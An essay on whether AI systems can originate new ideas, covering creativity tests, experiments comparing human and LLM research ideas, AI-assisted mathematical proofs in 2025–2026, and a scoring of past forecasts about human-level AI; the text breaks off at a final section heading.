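Suppose a chess program, on its eighth move in a familiar position, gives up a pawn that every textbook recommends protecting. The sacrifice proves sound, and grandmasters adopt it within a year. Whether the program originated this opening depends on what "originate" means.

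A chess program may play an opening that is new to its makers. Machines surprised Turing with this kind of novelty, and almost every strong chess program achieves it, because it plays much better than its programmers.

The chess program's sacrifice may be new to history if nobody has played or published it before, which a player can check in a database of past games. But novelty alone is easy to achieve. There are about 69 trillion ways to play the first five moves on each side, so a program that moved at random would soon play a game nobody had played before. Boden, a philosopher of creativity, required creative products to be valuable and surprising as well as novel, as Riedl notes in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (2014). The grandmasters' interest is evidence that the sacrifice has value.

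The program's sacrifice may be new in kind. Boden distinguished combining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, exploring the possibilities within an accepted set of rules, and transforming the rules so that new ideas become possible. The program combined familiar ideas if it joined a pawn move from one opening to an arrangement of pieces from another, and it explored if it looked further along a known line than anyone had before. The sacrifice would be closer to transformation if it made players give up a principle that had kept them from considering a whole family of positions, though the rules of chess would stay the same.

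Lastly, the opening may come from the machine rather than from its sources. If the program trained on millions of human games, a critic can give the players much of the credit. But DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in 2017 from the rules alone, by playing against itself, so no human game contributed to its openings. The critic could still credit the people who wrote the learning program and the rules, but every grandmaster also learned the rules from somebody, so by that standard no person has originated an opening either.

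A forecast that machines will do human-level research depends on whether they can produce valuable ideas that no one has had before, regardless of who deserves credit for them.

### Whether a fixed output can be new

The argument that no machine could ever originate anything needs something like these steps:

1. A machine's program and data fix everything it produces.
2. Whoever supplied the program and data therefore supplied the output.
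3. A machine doesn't originate what somebody else supplied.

Step 1 is nearly true. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, but rolling dice doesn't make an idea the machine's own. The best case for step 2 comes from information theory. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. If a program p computes an output o from data d, then

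K(o) ≤ K(p) + K(d) + c,

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on o, p or d. In this sense, no deterministic program ever prints more information than went into it.

But Kolmogorov complexity (K) measures the length of the shortest description of a text, not how hard it is to produce the text from that description. A short program can list every proof in arithmetic, so by this measure the complete list contains hardly more information than the axioms. Mathematicians still have to find the theorems worth having. The rules of chess likewise determine which openings are sound, but the players who find those openings deserve the credit for them, not the inventors of the game.

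The same reasoning would imply that people cannot originate ideas either. Nobody chooses their genes or upbringing, and if these and later experiences determine what a person thinks, the credit for Einstein's ideas would belong to his parents, teachers and surroundings.

A defender can answer that people have free will, so their past doesn't fix what they think. Vice reported that the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord has connected originality with free will in this way. This answer relies on a disputed theory of free will, and the defender would still have to show that such freedom produces ideas no machine could reach.

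A better answer is that people get some of their material directly from the world. Darwin saw the Galápagos Islands for himself, whereas a language model starts from what other people wrote. A system that only reads can't notice what nobody has recorded. This limitation matters less for a model that runs its own experiments, and it would largely disappear for one that controlled a laboratory. The objection therefore applies to certain ways of building and using machines, which engineers can change.

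### The Lovelace tests

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), complained that Turing's test encourages programmers to trick the judges. In their own test the judge is, in effect, the machine's designer. As Riedl states it, a machine a that a person h designed passes if and only if:

- a produces an output o;
- a did so by a process it can repeat, and not through a hardware fault;
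- h, or anybody with h's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how a produced o.

Whether a neural network passes the test depends on what counts as an explanation. If redoing the arithmetic counts, no machine could pass, because its engineers have every weight and can always explain its output that way. Riedl reports the criticism that anyone able to build the machine could also explain its output, given enough time. Learning doesn't change this, because the designer could work out what data led to the result.

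On another reading, an explanation has to identify the ideas that led to the output. Large models then pass the test far too easily, because researchers can trace only part of what happens inside them. A dull answer could count as original just because nobody could trace it, and a better tracing tool would make it unoriginal without changing the model. Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020) defends the test against claims that a machine has passed it, arguing that surprising results aren't the same as creativity. That is reasonable, but the test then needs a separate standard for creativity.

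Riedl's version of the test gives the machine's designer no role. A human evaluator chooses a type of work, such as a story or a painting, and sets conditions for it in ordinary language. A referee vetoes any demand that would be unrealistic for an average person. The machine passes if the evaluator agrees that the work is of the right type and meets every condition. The work doesn't have to be beautiful, or better than an unskilled person could manage. Riedl's example is a love story with an alien abduction, in which the girl and a talking cat save the world.

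To compare machines, each evaluator sets one condition, then two, and so on until the machine first fails, at test nᵢ for evaluator i. With |H| evaluators, the score is

(Σ nᵢ) / |H|.

In Riedl's Lovelace 2.0 test, a machine that first failed at four, six and eight conditions with three different judges would score 6, the average. The test has no pass mark. Riedl wrote in 2014 that no story generator could pass, but a chatbot can now write his example story about the cat in seconds.

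This test's weakness as a measure of origination is that the evaluator supplies much of the idea, including the aliens and the cat. *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, lists the large amount of human work involved as a drawback, and calls the 2001 test "rather abstract".

### Wolf's obedient students

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, made a modern form of the objection in *The Einstein AI model* in March 2025. He was responding to a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could fit a century of scientific discoveries into five or ten years. Wolf had been an excellent student and then, by his own account, a mediocre researcher. He could predict what an examiner would ask but couldn't invent anything that wasn't already in a book.

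Wolf thinks AI companies are training the same kind of student. Their benchmarks consist of hard questions with known answers, whereas great discoveries come from people who ask new questions or suspect that the textbooks are wrong, as Copernicus did. He thinks that models mostly fill in gaps between what people already know, and that on current trends we will get "yes-men on servers".

Many people had offered Move 37 as a counterexample. DeepMind's AlphaGo played the move against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and it astonished professional players. Wolf calls it a top student's answer to a problem defined by the rules of Go. He argues that to match Einstein, a machine would have to do something more like inventing Go. In Boden's terms, Wolf accepts that machines explore but doubts that they transform. Nolan (2025) reports in *AI is more likely to create a generation of 'yes-men on servers'*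 that Wolf was still making the argument in June 2025.

Unlike the argument about fixed outputs, Wolf's is about how companies train models, and he hopes they will find a way to reward models for doubting what they have learned. His argument could therefore stop being true well before 2076. He also sets a very high standard. He estimates that such shifts happen once or twice a year in all of science, so nearly all scientists go their whole careers without one, and a machine could match them without one too. Even Copernicus falls short if the idea has to be new to history, because the Greek astronomer Aristarchus had put the Sun at the centre about eighteen centuries earlier, and Copernicus knew of him.

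### Research ideas from people and machines

Several experiments have tested the everyday kind of originality that ordinary researchers need. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared 49 researchers in natural language processing with an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each researcher had ten days to write up one idea for a new way of prompting language models. The agent searched for related papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest. A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style, and 79 experts reviewed them without knowing the source.

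On a scale of 1 to 10, the agent's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the researchers' 4.84, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The agent scored slightly lower on feasibility and slightly higher overall, but those differences could be due to chance. The researchers probably weren't at their best, since 37 of the 49 thought of their idea on the spot. Reviewers also agreed on which ideas were good only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Like Turing's small atomic pile, the agent soon stopped producing anything new, and only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas it generated on a topic were distinct.

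Reviewers can mistake a strange idea for a good one, so the same team had people carry out the ideas. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each received a random idea within their chosen topics. The AI had produced 24 of the ideas, and people had produced 19. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on the work and wrote short papers. Another 58 experts then reviewed the projects without knowing whether each idea came from the AI or a person.

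| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, carried out | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. They also ended up lower on every measure, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. Reviewers of the finished work could see problems that were not apparent in the proposals, such as a method that hardly improved on a much simpler one.

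Luck may explain part of the fall. The AI ideas that researchers carried out had scored 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI's ideas in the earlier study. When reviewers agree so little, unusually high scores tend to drop when ideas are scored again. That would account for roughly half a point of the 1.9-point fall, so the main finding probably holds.

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, used 11,683 published papers to test nine models newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now more than two years old. They gave each model the titles and abstracts of earlier work that had probably inspired a paper, and asked for a new idea. Combining or unifying existing work was the main method in 5.1% of the human papers and in 22.5% to 38.7% of the models' ideas, depending on the model. Models seem to rely more than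 people on combination, the first of Boden's three methods. But the researchers instructed the models to look for gaps across the papers, which encourages combination, and most of the models' ideas still used some other method.

Wolf suggested testing a model on a discovery too recent for it to know about, to see whether it would ask the right questions. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) came fairly close to this in *IdeaTaste*. They had six models write more than 90,000 proposals based on the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025, and compared these with papers published in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18% as well as the papers matched one another. The models often chose the same problems as people but rarely the same approaches.

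An original idea might not match anything, so a low matching score could be a good sign. To test this, eleven reviewers rated 192 proposals and papers without knowing which were which. On a scale of 100, the models' proposals averaged 38.5 overall and the human papers 49.5. For expected success, the proposals averaged 50.4 and the papers 70.7. Proposals that matched no human paper averaged only 46.6 for expected success, so few of them seem to have been good ideas that people had overlooked. The comparison somewhat favours people, because authors tend to publish ideas that worked and nobody had tried the proposals. Also, none of the six models was a leading one.

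Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, tested leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The models read seven papers from August and September 2026 and proposed 415 small follow-up experiments, and other AI agents ran nearly all of them. AI judges rated 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. Of those, 73 also went beyond the paper in a way few researchers would have thought of.

About 24% of the experiments tested one of the paper's own claims, so the models' proposals don't simply take the text as true, though a paper a few weeks old is much easier to doubt than a textbook. Only 5% opened a new direction. Kanke didn't ask any people to propose experiments, so nobody knows whether 73 out of 415 is a low score, and most experiments that people run are fairly obvious too.

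The models were worse at choosing among their ideas. When they ranked their proposals before anyone ran them, their top choices weren't measurably better than the experiments they had written down first. Si and colleagues suggest using the results of finished projects as a training signal. This would suit experiments like Kanke's, each of which had to run within 45 minutes on a single graphics chip. It would be harder to apply to ideas like Copernicus's, which astronomers took more than a century to accept.

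## Checking AI mathematics for new ideas

Mathematics is the best subject for testing whether machines originate ideas. Mathematicians can often judge a proof in weeks, and a computer can sometimes do it in hours, whereas astronomers took generations to judge Copernicus's theory. A proof is either valid or it isn't, so nobody has to rely on reviewers who barely agree with one another. Mathematicians also publish most of what they prove and cite the results they use, so a specialist can usually trace where a method came from.

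Much of the checking is now automatic. A mathematician or an AI model writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program verifies that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem they meant, because the program would also accept a valid proof of a different theorem.

### Answers that were already in print

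In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Thomas Bloom, whose website lists the many hundreds of questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, soon explained the mistake. He marks a problem as open when he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that already contained the answers. Weil deleted the post.

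The search was useful, but it produced no new mathematics, and checking the proofs would not have revealed that. Any announced result raises other questions too. Was the problem really open? Has a program or an independent expert checked the proof? What did people supply, including the choice of problem and any hints? Had somebody already published the method, perhaps for a different problem? Does the proof contain an idea new to specialists, or did the machine search for a long time among ideas they already knew?

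In a paper on an open problem that GPT-5 had solved, the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt labelled every paragraph as human or AI and linked to the prompts and transcripts, as The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* describes. The labels don't capture the whole human contribution, since a person still wrote the prompts and decided which output to keep. GPT-5's proof used techniques from a different area of algebraic geometry instead of the customary ones.

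Real solutions to Erdős's problems followed. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved his unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls the conjecture the first somewhat famous problem that a language model resolved.

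### The Navier–Stokes proof and its ancestors

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water or air moves under pressure, friction and outside forces. For about ninety years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on September 8, 2026, proves that it can. The problem had been open since at least 2000, when the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify a Lean version.

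OpenAI's staff chose the problem and managed the search. On September 1 they heard a rumour that two of the Clay Institute's problems had been solved, and they set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on an easier question, whether the Euler equations, which leave out friction, can blow up. When those agents succeeded, the staff moved other agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect each group's most useful insights and pass them to other groups, including the one that won. According to OpenAI, all the insights came from the agents.

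The main idea behind the method was already in print. The equations are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f,

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f the outside force. Any flow of an incompressible fluid satisfies this equation if one chooses f to fit. A mathematician can therefore write down a flow that blows up and calculate the force it would need. Usually that force blows up too, and the Clay problem requires a smooth one. The other terms have to grow without limit and yet cancel so precisely that only something smooth is left over. In OpenAI's proof, a vortex shrinks and stretches as it spins faster, and the terms cancel in this way.

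According to Scientific American, most experts used to leave the force f out when writing the problem down because they assumed it made no difference. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, saw that it might matter. They combined an infinite sequence of flows, none of which blows up, into a single flow that does. By 2023 they had made this work for a version of the Euler equations, but only with a rough force. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on their work. It also reports that Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, considers Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

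| Announced | Who | Equations | Outside force |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2023 | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa | Euler | Rough |
| September 7, 2026 | Buckmaster and Alpöge | Euler | Smooth |
| September 8, 2026 | OpenAI | Euler | None |
| September 8, 2026 | OpenAI | Navier–Stokes | Smooth |
| November 20, 2026 | Buckmaster and Alpöge | Navier–Stokes | None |

The machines took the last step, from a rough force to a smooth one. The method's inventors had tried this step and failed, so it was valuable and new to history. But it was exploration within a known approach that a person had thought of.

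### Who should get the credit

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been pursuing the same published strategy for about a year. They worked together privately and used AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By mid-August they had a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. Buckmaster says OpenAI turned to this strategy only after hearing about his and Alpöge's work. He had put drafts into Codex throughout the project and asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on them. He says he doesn't know and isn't accusing anyone.

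OpenAI acknowledges that the rumour that prompted its effort turned out to be about the pair, and it recognises their priority on the Euler equations with a smooth force. It denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before its release. It says it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. According to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, OpenAI also says that nothing Buckmaster typed into Codex in the previous two months could have influenced the model. Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work* reports that Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher who dealt with Buckmaster, called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

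If OpenAI is right about the two months, the August breakthrough can't have entered the model's training data, though older drafts might have. The agents could also have found the route without any drafts. A blowup with a smooth force counts as a solution to the official problem, OpenAI gave that version to some of its groups, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. Buckmaster is suspicious because he knew of almost nobody else working on forced blowup. Outsiders can't settle the question without seeing the training data.

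The dispute matters more for who deserves credit than for whether machines originate ideas. Buckmaster says a language model wrote the first proof of the pair's Euler result, and that it was the most horrendous proof he had ever read. So even if some of their work did reach OpenAI, a good deal of the last step probably came from a machine.

In November Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that a fluid can blow up with no outside force. This is a stronger result than OpenAI's earlier blowup proof, which left that question open. The new proof also couldn't use a convenient part of the earlier method, which was to let the force f absorb whatever failed to cancel. On his blog, the mathematician Terence Tao lists the proof together with one for the Euler equations without a force, which the pair wrote with Matei Coiculescu. Both proofs are heavily AI-assisted and have versions that a computer can check.

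### A minimum spanning tree in linear time

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every point in a network with the smallest total weight, where a link's weight might be the length of cable between two towns. For decades computer scientists wanted a method that always finds this tree in time proportional to the number of possible links, without making random choices.

The problem was still open in the summer of 2026. The entry *Minimum Spanning Tree* in an online list of open problems, last verified on August 10, lists Bernard Chazelle's method from 2000 as the record. Its running time is proportional to m × α(m, n) for a network with n points and m possible links. The factor α grows so slowly that it would be at most 4 for any network anyone could store, but it does grow, so the method fell just short of a running time proportional to m.

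On November 23 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), which removes the factor. They say the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (GPT-6.2 Astra), with minimal intellectual intervention from people. They carefully verified the argument and then simplified it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes this in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) and adds that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, once spent about two years on the problem.

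Researchers rarely disclaim credit for a famous result, so this is good evidence about who had the ideas. In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, Aaronson mentions another case, in which four researchers improved a method for measuring quantum systems and credit the main ideas to an earlier OpenAI model. But researchers know only which ideas they supplied themselves, and can't be sure that no older paper in the model's training data contains something similar.

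The list of open problems mentions a method that Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published in 2002. They proved that it was as fast as any method can be, apart from a constant factor, but nobody could say exactly how fast that was. The new result implies that their method has run in linear time all along. The advance is therefore more a gain in understanding than a faster program, and understanding is what most mathematicians hope to get from a proof.

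### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some that are easy to find, lie on a single line. If they do, a standard formula for estimating how many primes lie below a given number is always very accurate, and for the 37.6 billion primes below a trillion it is off by at most about 1.1 million.

Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026, the same day as the unforced Navier–Stokes result. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. By the next day, the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library had certified it. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files was the Riemann hypothesis, and separate programs then checked the proof. It also covers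 a generalised version, about a wider family of functions, which Jonathan Keating of Oxford calls "vastly more important".

Alpöge worked with an internal version of Anthropic's Claude for about six weeks. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he steered the search towards certain approaches, and Claude proposed and developed arguments. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports, for example, that Claude suggested how long a chain of theta lifts the argument should use. Theta lifts carry information from one kind of symmetric function to another. Alpöge says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and that he has only a limited command of some of the mathematics involved. The parts of the proof that use this mathematics can hardly have come from him, though they may have come from the literature.

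Nobody yet knows how much of the proof is new. In October OpenAI proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians who analysed that proof found many familiar ideas. Keating says it used ideas that people had toyed with but had perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. His first impression of the November proof is that it has "completely different ingredients", according to the Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*.

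According to Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #221*, Tao thinks it draws on the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a set of connections between number theory and other fields. It could therefore be a new combination of known ingredients.

The proof's length makes its ancestry hard to trace. Kevin Bridson, who...

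## Scoring past forecasts, sceptical and optimistic

People have been forecasting human-level machine intelligence for more than seventy years, and many of their dates have now passed. A forecast about mathematics has also turned out to be too late. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median researcher in AI Impacts' survey of December 2024 expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026.

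### Marking the claim and the reason separately

Scoring a forecast starts with writing down the claim, its date, the observation that would settle it, and the forecaster's reason. The claim and the reason get separate marks. Suppose somebody said in 1990 that no computer would beat the world chess champion within five years, because chess takes imagination. The claim was right, but anyone who kept trusting the reason would have been surprised in 1997, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov.

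Philosophical arguments often contain no explicit claim that can be checked, so Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, suggest reducing each argument to what it implies about behaviour. Lucas, for example, argued from Gödel's theorem that minds can't be machines. Armstrong and Sotala replace this with the weaker claim that self-reference will cause trouble for advanced AI that its programmers will have to deal with, which is easier to check and more likely to be true. They warn that the method is easy to abuse, because people can weaken the arguments they like until they are safe and exaggerate the others until they fail.

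Sceptics make three kinds of claim: "never", "not by this date" and "not by this method". They often move from one to another without noticing. A single success refutes "never", but no number of failures can confirm it. "Not by this date" can be judged true or false when the date arrives. "Not by this method" is refuted only if somebody succeeds with that method.

Scoring also has to correct for an advantage that sceptics have. If human-level machine intelligence arrives in 2060, a person who has said "not this year" every year since 1950 will have been right 110 times out of 111. A reader who commented on *AI prediction case study 2*, a post by Armstrong, Sotala and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh about the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, compared such a critic to a program that is meant to sort things into classes A and B but always answers A. If three-quarters of the things are A, the program scores 75%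 without being able to tell the classes apart. Sceptics earn credit when they make a claim more specific than "no" that turns out to be true.

### The first deadlines

Turing's forecast in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) is unusually easy to score. He wrote that in about fifty years, a computer with a memory of about 10⁹ binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes.

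Turing was right about the hardware, since a good home computer in 2000 had the memory he predicted, but programs of that time were nowhere near good enough. *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, a sceptical essay written around 2000 for American Heritage, gives a first-hand account of judging a yearly contest based on Turing's test, where a couple of questions were always enough to pick out the computer. One program's answer to a question about pets was that guinea pigs are about as smart as cucumbers.

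Machines reached Turing's standard by 2025, about 25 years later than he forecast. In Jones and Bergen's games, judges picked the real person over GPT-4.5 only 27% of the time. LLaMa-3.1, which also met the standard, has 405 billion weights and needs thousands of times the memory Turing allowed. Turing was more cautious about a harder test with no questions barred. On BBC radio in 1952, he said it would take at least a hundred years for a machine to stand a chance.

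Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, was much bolder. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the predictions for the next ten years that Simon made in a 1957 talk. Others soon made their own predictions.

| Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
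| Simon, 1957: a computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1967 | A program settled an open problem in algebra in 1996, and AI solved far more famous ones in 2026 |
| Herbert Gelernter, 1960: machines will prove interesting theorems in number theory | 1963 | Decades late |
| Simon, 1965: machines will do any work a man can do | 1985 | Not yet |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967: the problem of creating AI will be substantially solved "within a generation" | About 1997 | Not by then |

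Simon also predicted that a computer would write music that critics accepted as beautiful, and that most psychological theories would take the form of programs. The music forecast is hard to score because he didn't say which critics would count, or how many.

Simon's reasoning held up less well than some of his claims. In 1958 Simon, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw wrote that the new abilities would need only "moderate extrapolation" from existing programs, which imitated human rules of thumb. Deep Blue won at chess largely by examining about 200 million positions a second, which no person does. By 1982, according to American Heritage, Minsky was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

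### What Dreyfus got right

When Dreyfus wrote his critique for RAND, Simon's ten-year forecast had two years left to run. No chess program could yet play at amateur level, and in 1960 a ten-year-old novice had beaten the program by Newell, Shaw and Simon in 35 moves. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, with poor results. Dreyfus saw early, dramatic success followed by unexpected difficulties in every part of the field.

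He explained the difficulties with the example of betting on a horse race. A gambler usually looks at the horse's age, its jockey and its past results. Sometimes something else decides the race, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between the jockey and the owner. People can keep such possibilities at the edge of their attention without listing them. A program would have to either examine every fact that might matter, which would take forever, or leave some out and occasionally miss one that matters.

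Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four areas according to how much they depend on this kind of background awareness.

| Area | Examples | Dreyfus's verdict in 1965 | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Memory games, word-by-word translation | Computers can do it | Routine |
| Simple formal | Tic-tac-toe, checkers, elementary logic | Computers can do it | Routine |
| Complex formal | Chess, Go, harder mathematics | Only to a small extent | Machines beat the best players at both games, and AI proved the Riemann hypothesis |
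| Non-formal | Riddles, translating ordinary language, recognising distorted patterns | Beyond digital computers | Neural networks do much of it on digital computers |

He was right about the dates, because computers met none of Simon's deadlines. He was also largely right about the method. Researchers spent decades writing down rules for language and common sense, and around 2000 the company Cycorp was still adding to a database of millions of such entries.

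He mistook a problem with one method for a limit on digital computers. He wrote that "near or far off, there does exist a boundary", and suspected it was near. He quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who thought that recognising patterns might need a new type of computer whose individual components don't do simple, easily described jobs. That describes neural networks fairly well, yet engineers run them on ordinary digital chips.

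Dreyfus accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical system that processes information, including the brain. He thought this was no help in practice, because nobody knew the brain's equations and solving them would take far too long. Training a neural network avoids both problems, since engineers can adjust its weights until its answers improve without knowing or solving those equations.

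Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) include Dreyfus among the five cases in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. In their post on the case, they call his predictions astoundingly prescient for 1965 and find that he was often right for the right reasons, going wrong mainly by pushing his conclusions to extremes. They also think that computer scientists at the time had fair grounds for doubting him, because he was an outsider contradicting the whole field. After losing a chess game to a program called Mac Hack in 1967, Dreyfus complained that he had never said computers couldn't play chess. That is true, since he had called the difficulty with chess a practical one, though he did claim that computers were limited in principle at non-formal activity.

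Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, checked the four fields that Dreyfus thought were stagnating and judged that neural networks beat people at games, translation and pattern recognition, but not yet at problem solving. Two years later AI had solved some of the best-known problems in mathematics, though people are still better at judging which problems are worth solving.

### Whether experts beat amateurs

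Simon and Minsky were leading experts, and their dates were badly wrong. To find out whether experts do better in general, Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 published predictions about AI, 95 of which gave some date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed followed a similar pattern.

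They found little support for another popular theory, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. Their main conclusion was that experts predicted no differently from amateurs or from people whose predictions had already failed.

Part of that conclusion came from a misread spreadsheet. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explained in 2016 that Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded how someone had justified a prediction, which did not reliably show whether that person was an expert. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake.

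Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them. Among people working on AGI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead. The figure was 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else, half of whose predictions were more than 75 years ahead. Nobody can tell from these figures which group is more accurate, because there are so few predictions and no human-level machine to check them against.

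There are still good reasons to expect experts to be poor at forecasting human-level AI. Experts predict well when they soon find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but somebody who predicts when human-level AI will arrive may have to wait a lifetime. Armstrong and Sotala add that people are much better at estimating how long hard work will take than when somebody will have a new idea. For example, they took the age of the Riemann hypothesis as a hint that a proof wasn't close, but Alpöge released one fourteen years later.

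Published predictions can also misrepresent what a field believes. The database apparently counted Michie's 1973 poll of 67 computer scientists as a single prediction. About two-thirds of those scientists expected human-level machines to take around fifty years or longer, a far better forecast than Simon's or Minsky's. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that dates in public statements are a little under a decade earlier than those in surveys, and that choosing optimistic respondents brings the dates forward by about two decades.

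### An argued "no" from 2009

Students at the University of Melbourne argued in *Will there be human level artificial intelligence in the next 50 years?* (October 13, 2009) that this was unlikely. They wrote the essay for a class on professional issues in computing, and it contains mistakes, such as giving the human brain 60,000 neurons instead of about 86 billion. It is useful here because the students state their reasons clearly enough for each one to be checked.

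The students considered building human-level AI by combining many special-purpose programs or by copying the brain. They thought either approach would take longer than fifty years.

Against the first approach, they argued that existing programs worked only in narrow areas. Deep Blue could play chess and nothing else, and computers couldn't reliably recognise objects. In 2015 neural networks made slightly fewer errors on ImageNet's photographs than Andrej Karpathy, then a graduate student, who had practised on them. Sorting photographs into 1,000 categories is only part of human vision, but an obstacle they expected to help hold back AI until 2059 had largely gone within six years.

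The students described a chatbot as a huge database of questions and answers. It couldn't "come up with new things", they wrote, and nobody could write a program containing every possible reply. They were right about the program, because Block's lookup table would fill the universe. But they wrongly concluded that a program could hardly communicate like a human, since a language model works out its replies instead of looking them up. Chatbots now hold long conversations, and AI has produced mathematical arguments that specialists had looked for and not found. The remaining sceptics doubt whether machines can ask important new questions, a much higher standard than the essay's.

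The students argued against copying the brain by citing an estimate that it would take a computer doing 38 thousand trillion operations a second, 413 times as fast as the fastest machine. That speed was about 8.7 doublings away, or about 17 years at one doubling every two years, which they rounded to 20. But they set this result aside, citing a forecast that making chips with features smaller than 18 nanometres would be uneconomic after 2014, and concluded that the shortage of computing power was unlikely to change much in fifty years.

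China's Sunway TaihuLight passed 38 thousand trillion operations a second in 2016, seven years later. The students had compared the target with an older machine about a twelfth as fast as the actual record holder, and chipmakers kept fitting more transistors onto chips.

Their other objection to copying the brain was that neuroscientists didn't understand how billions of cells form working circuits. It has held up well, as nobody has simulated a whole human brain since. The most capable current systems didn't need such a simulation. Companies built them by training very large networks on text and tasks, a third approach the students did not consider, although they mentioned neural networks several times.

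The claim stays open until October 2059. An argument that two methods will fail supports a fifty-year forecast only if nobody finds another method in that time. Some of the students' other points are still fair. They noted that a program driving a car across America couldn't learn from the trip, and today's language models don't usually change their weights during use either. They observed that Honda's walking robot ASIMO failed whenever something unexpected happened, and robots still lag far behind software.

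### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

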